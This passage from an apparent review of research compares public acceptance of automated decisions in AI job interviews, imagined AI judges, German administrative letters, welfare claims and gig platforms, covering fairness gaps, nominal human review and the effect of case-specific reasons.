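*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company after the study ended. Applicants elsewhere have been less willing to complete an AI interview. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers advertised four real jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, but only 1,108 finished it. The researchers attribute the low completion rate to the interview's length of 30 to 40 minutes. They did not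 invite anyone to an equally long interview with a person, so the figure does not show how many applicants objected to the AI.

### Judges and algorithms

Defendants cannot choose their judge, and they have more to lose than job applicants. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two early experiments in which ordinary people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the AI proceedings included a hearing or the AI's decisions were easier to interpret.

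Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested whether people would see algorithmic decisions as being as fair as human ones if a human had the final say. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who first considered an algorithm's recommendation. The researchers also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief, according to the abstract of an earlier version with the same title (Tinbergen Institute, 2025). Participants considered the algorithm alone less fair than the human alone, but adding a human judge eliminated the difference overall, even when the review was minimal.

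Courts could therefore use nominal human oversight to make an algorithm acceptable to the public without improving its decisions. Chen and colleagues call this risk of legitimising a flawed system "human-washing". The appeal judges in Amsterdam rejected Uber's human review as little more than symbolic, but most of these participants seem to have been satisfied with very little oversight.

Adding a human judge closed the gap between robot and human courts completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In the earlier version of the study, the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Perhaps Black participants trusted human judges less, and so saw less harm in replacing one and less benefit in adding one. Similarly, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2024 American study in which participants generally preferred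 human judges, but ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did.

None of this necessarily shows aversion to machines themselves, because participants may have expected an algorithm to make worse decisions. Research on real bail decisions is mixed on whether algorithms do make worse decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, describes one study in which judges struggled with high-risk defendants more than an algorithm did. In another, a risk-assessment tool misclassified defendants more often than judges did, and its recommendations on cash bail were unnecessarily harsh. Participants in the fairness experiments also judged imaginary cases, and someone facing prison might care much more about how closely the judge had read the file.

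### Public offices and the reasons they give

Government agencies send many decisions by letter, so the recipient may never meet the person who decided. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) used such letters to vary both the decision-maker and the terms. They asked 4,250 Germans to read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother applying for a daycare place, and a student applying for a master's programme.

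Some participants saw letters signed by a person, while others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Some letters gave no reason, and some mentioned only "applicable regulations" or a general rule. Others gave a reason specific to the case, such as that the daycare centres the mother had chosen were full. Participants rated each decision's fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows the average difference in rating from a human decision with no reason, calculated from the published estimates.

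| | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 0 | −0.58 |
| Specific reason | +0.82 | +0.64 |

People considered an automated decision with a specific reason fairer than a human decision with none. A specific reason raised fairness ratings by 0.8 points for human decisions and 1.2 points for automated ones, which narrowed the gap in favor of human decisions from about 0.6 points to 0.2. A vague reference to regulations did not narrow the gap. With specific reasons, the gap almost vanished for university admissions, but participants still rated automated daycare decisions about 0.3 points lower than human ones.

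This fits Yang and colleagues' study of Chinese delivery riders, who accepted a decision more readily if the explanation concerned their own case. But the human in the German study appeared only as a signature, so the result does not show how an automated letter compares with talking to a sympathetic official.

### What welfare claimants think

Most people in the German study were judging decisions that would never affect them. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) examined whether this matters by comparing people who receive benefits with people who do not. Governments hope that AI will speed up benefit decisions, but some systems have wrongly denied people money or accused them of fraud.

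In February 2022 the researchers surveyed 987 Americans, about 20% of whom were claimants. Participants considered 36 imaginary AI programs that would decide claims one to six weeks sooner than public servants, who took eight weeks, but would wrongly reject 5–30% more of them. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants were less willing to use the AI, and their answers averaged 5.9 points lower than non-claimants'. In a UK survey that September of 1,462 people, nearly half of whom claimed the benefit Universal Credit, the difference was 5.7 points.

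Part of this difference could come from the wording, because claimants answered about their own application and non-claimants about somebody else's. But non-claimants who were asked to answer from a claimant's perspective still overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI, by 6.4 points in the United States and by 4.2 in the UK, where accurate answers earned a small payment. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past or knew a claimant were not clearly more accurate.

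This is a reason for caution about scenario experiments in general. In their earlier work on AI managers, the same researchers suspected that such experiments exaggerate hostility to AI, but in this study people who imagined being claimants understated it. Office workers who imagine being couriers might overstate or understate couriers' hostility.

Most of the imaginary programs were less accurate than public servants, so disliking them was not strictly aversion to AI. The UK survey included one program that was as fast and accurate as a public servant. Participants still leaned slightly towards the public servant, with an average answer of 45.4 where 50 would be neutral. In December 2024 the researchers asked another 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave accuracy nearly as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much. A government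 that promotes AI as a way to shorten waiting times may therefore appeal more to non-claimants than to claimants.

The researchers also told some UK participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. Participants believed this, but it had no significant effect on their willingness to let the AI decide. This seems to conflict with gig workers' complaints about having nobody to appeal to. Perhaps participants had already assumed that an appeal was possible, or thought that a correction would come too late to pay the rent. A person who decides before a claim is rejected may also be more reassuring than one who can reverse the rejection later. The court experiments suggest this, but a proper test would have to compare both arrangements with similar claimants.

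Even satisfied claimants may not know whether a system is fair. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites an audit of a partly automated public employment service that covered about 497,000 records matching candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022. Overall results looked equal across groups but hid differences by age, salary and combinations of characteristics, which an individual could not have detected from a single decision.

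### How far the evidence from gig work carries

These settings differ from gig work in ways that affect how people react to a machine's authority. The table compares them on five features.

| Setting | Can people leave? | Can they appeal? | What is at stake? | Who sets the system's goals? | Do people trust the human alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gig platforms | Yes, but some cannot afford to | Often with little success | Income | The company | Unclear, because few studies include one |
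| ClueBot | Easily | Yes, and they can get the rules changed | Usually one edit | Developers, with the community's approval | Unclear |
| AI job interviews | Yes, by applying elsewhere | A human decides, but may not hear an appeal | A job offer | The recruitment company | About as much as the AI |
| AI judges (imagined) | Rarely | Usually, in existing courts | Up to years in prison | Lawmakers and courts | Mostly, but probably less among Black Americans |
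| Welfare offices | Only by giving up the benefit | Usually | Money for rent and food | The government | Slightly more than AI |

The best-supported inference from gig work is that people accept an automated decision more readily when they get a reason that applies to their own case. Chinese riders and German adults reacted similarly, although they judged very different decisions. Both studies used imagined decisions, so it is less certain that a good explanation would satisfy someone who had actually lost a week's pay or a daycare place.

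There is also fairly strong evidence that people who depend on a system are warier of it. The freelancers Rahman studied reacted differently to a secret score depending on how much they relied on the platform, and welfare claimants were less willing than other people to let an AI decide. But people who depend on a system have a lot at stake and also find it hard to leave, and these studies cannot show which matters more. The difference between claimants and non-claimants was also modest, about 6 points out of 100.

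Drivers' anger is weak evidence that people will reject AI everywhere. Most of the applicants in the Philippines accepted it, but they encountered it once, could apply elsewhere and knew that a person would decide. Their acceptance is equally weak evidence about drivers, who deal with the app all day and can lose their income if it suspends them.

Evidence about human review is also hard to apply from one setting to another. Participants in the court experiments were content with a brief review, but they were outsiders reading about it. Drivers who had received scripted replies from support staff had found out how little a review of their own cases could change, and they were furious. A public office that relied on the court experiments might add a token reviewer and please the public but anger the people whose claims it rejected.

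Gig studies also make it hard to tell distrust of software from distrust of the company that owns it. Uber can earn more by paying drivers less, so drivers have reason to suspect any system it designs. On Wikipedia, contributors and developers both wanted less vandalism, which may have made it easier for them to agree on changes to the bot. It is less clear whether welfare offices and claimants share a goal. Claimants want correct and prompt payments, but governments often use AI to look for fraud, and claimants may reasonably doubt that such a system is there to help them.

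Gig research offers the least guidance on whether people would prefer a human. Their preference seems to depend on which human they have in mind. Applicants reported less gender discrimination from the AI interviewer than from recruiters, and Black Americans saw less difference between a robot court and a human one. Workers who have had a biased or abusive boss might likewise welcome an AI manager on terms other workers would refuse.
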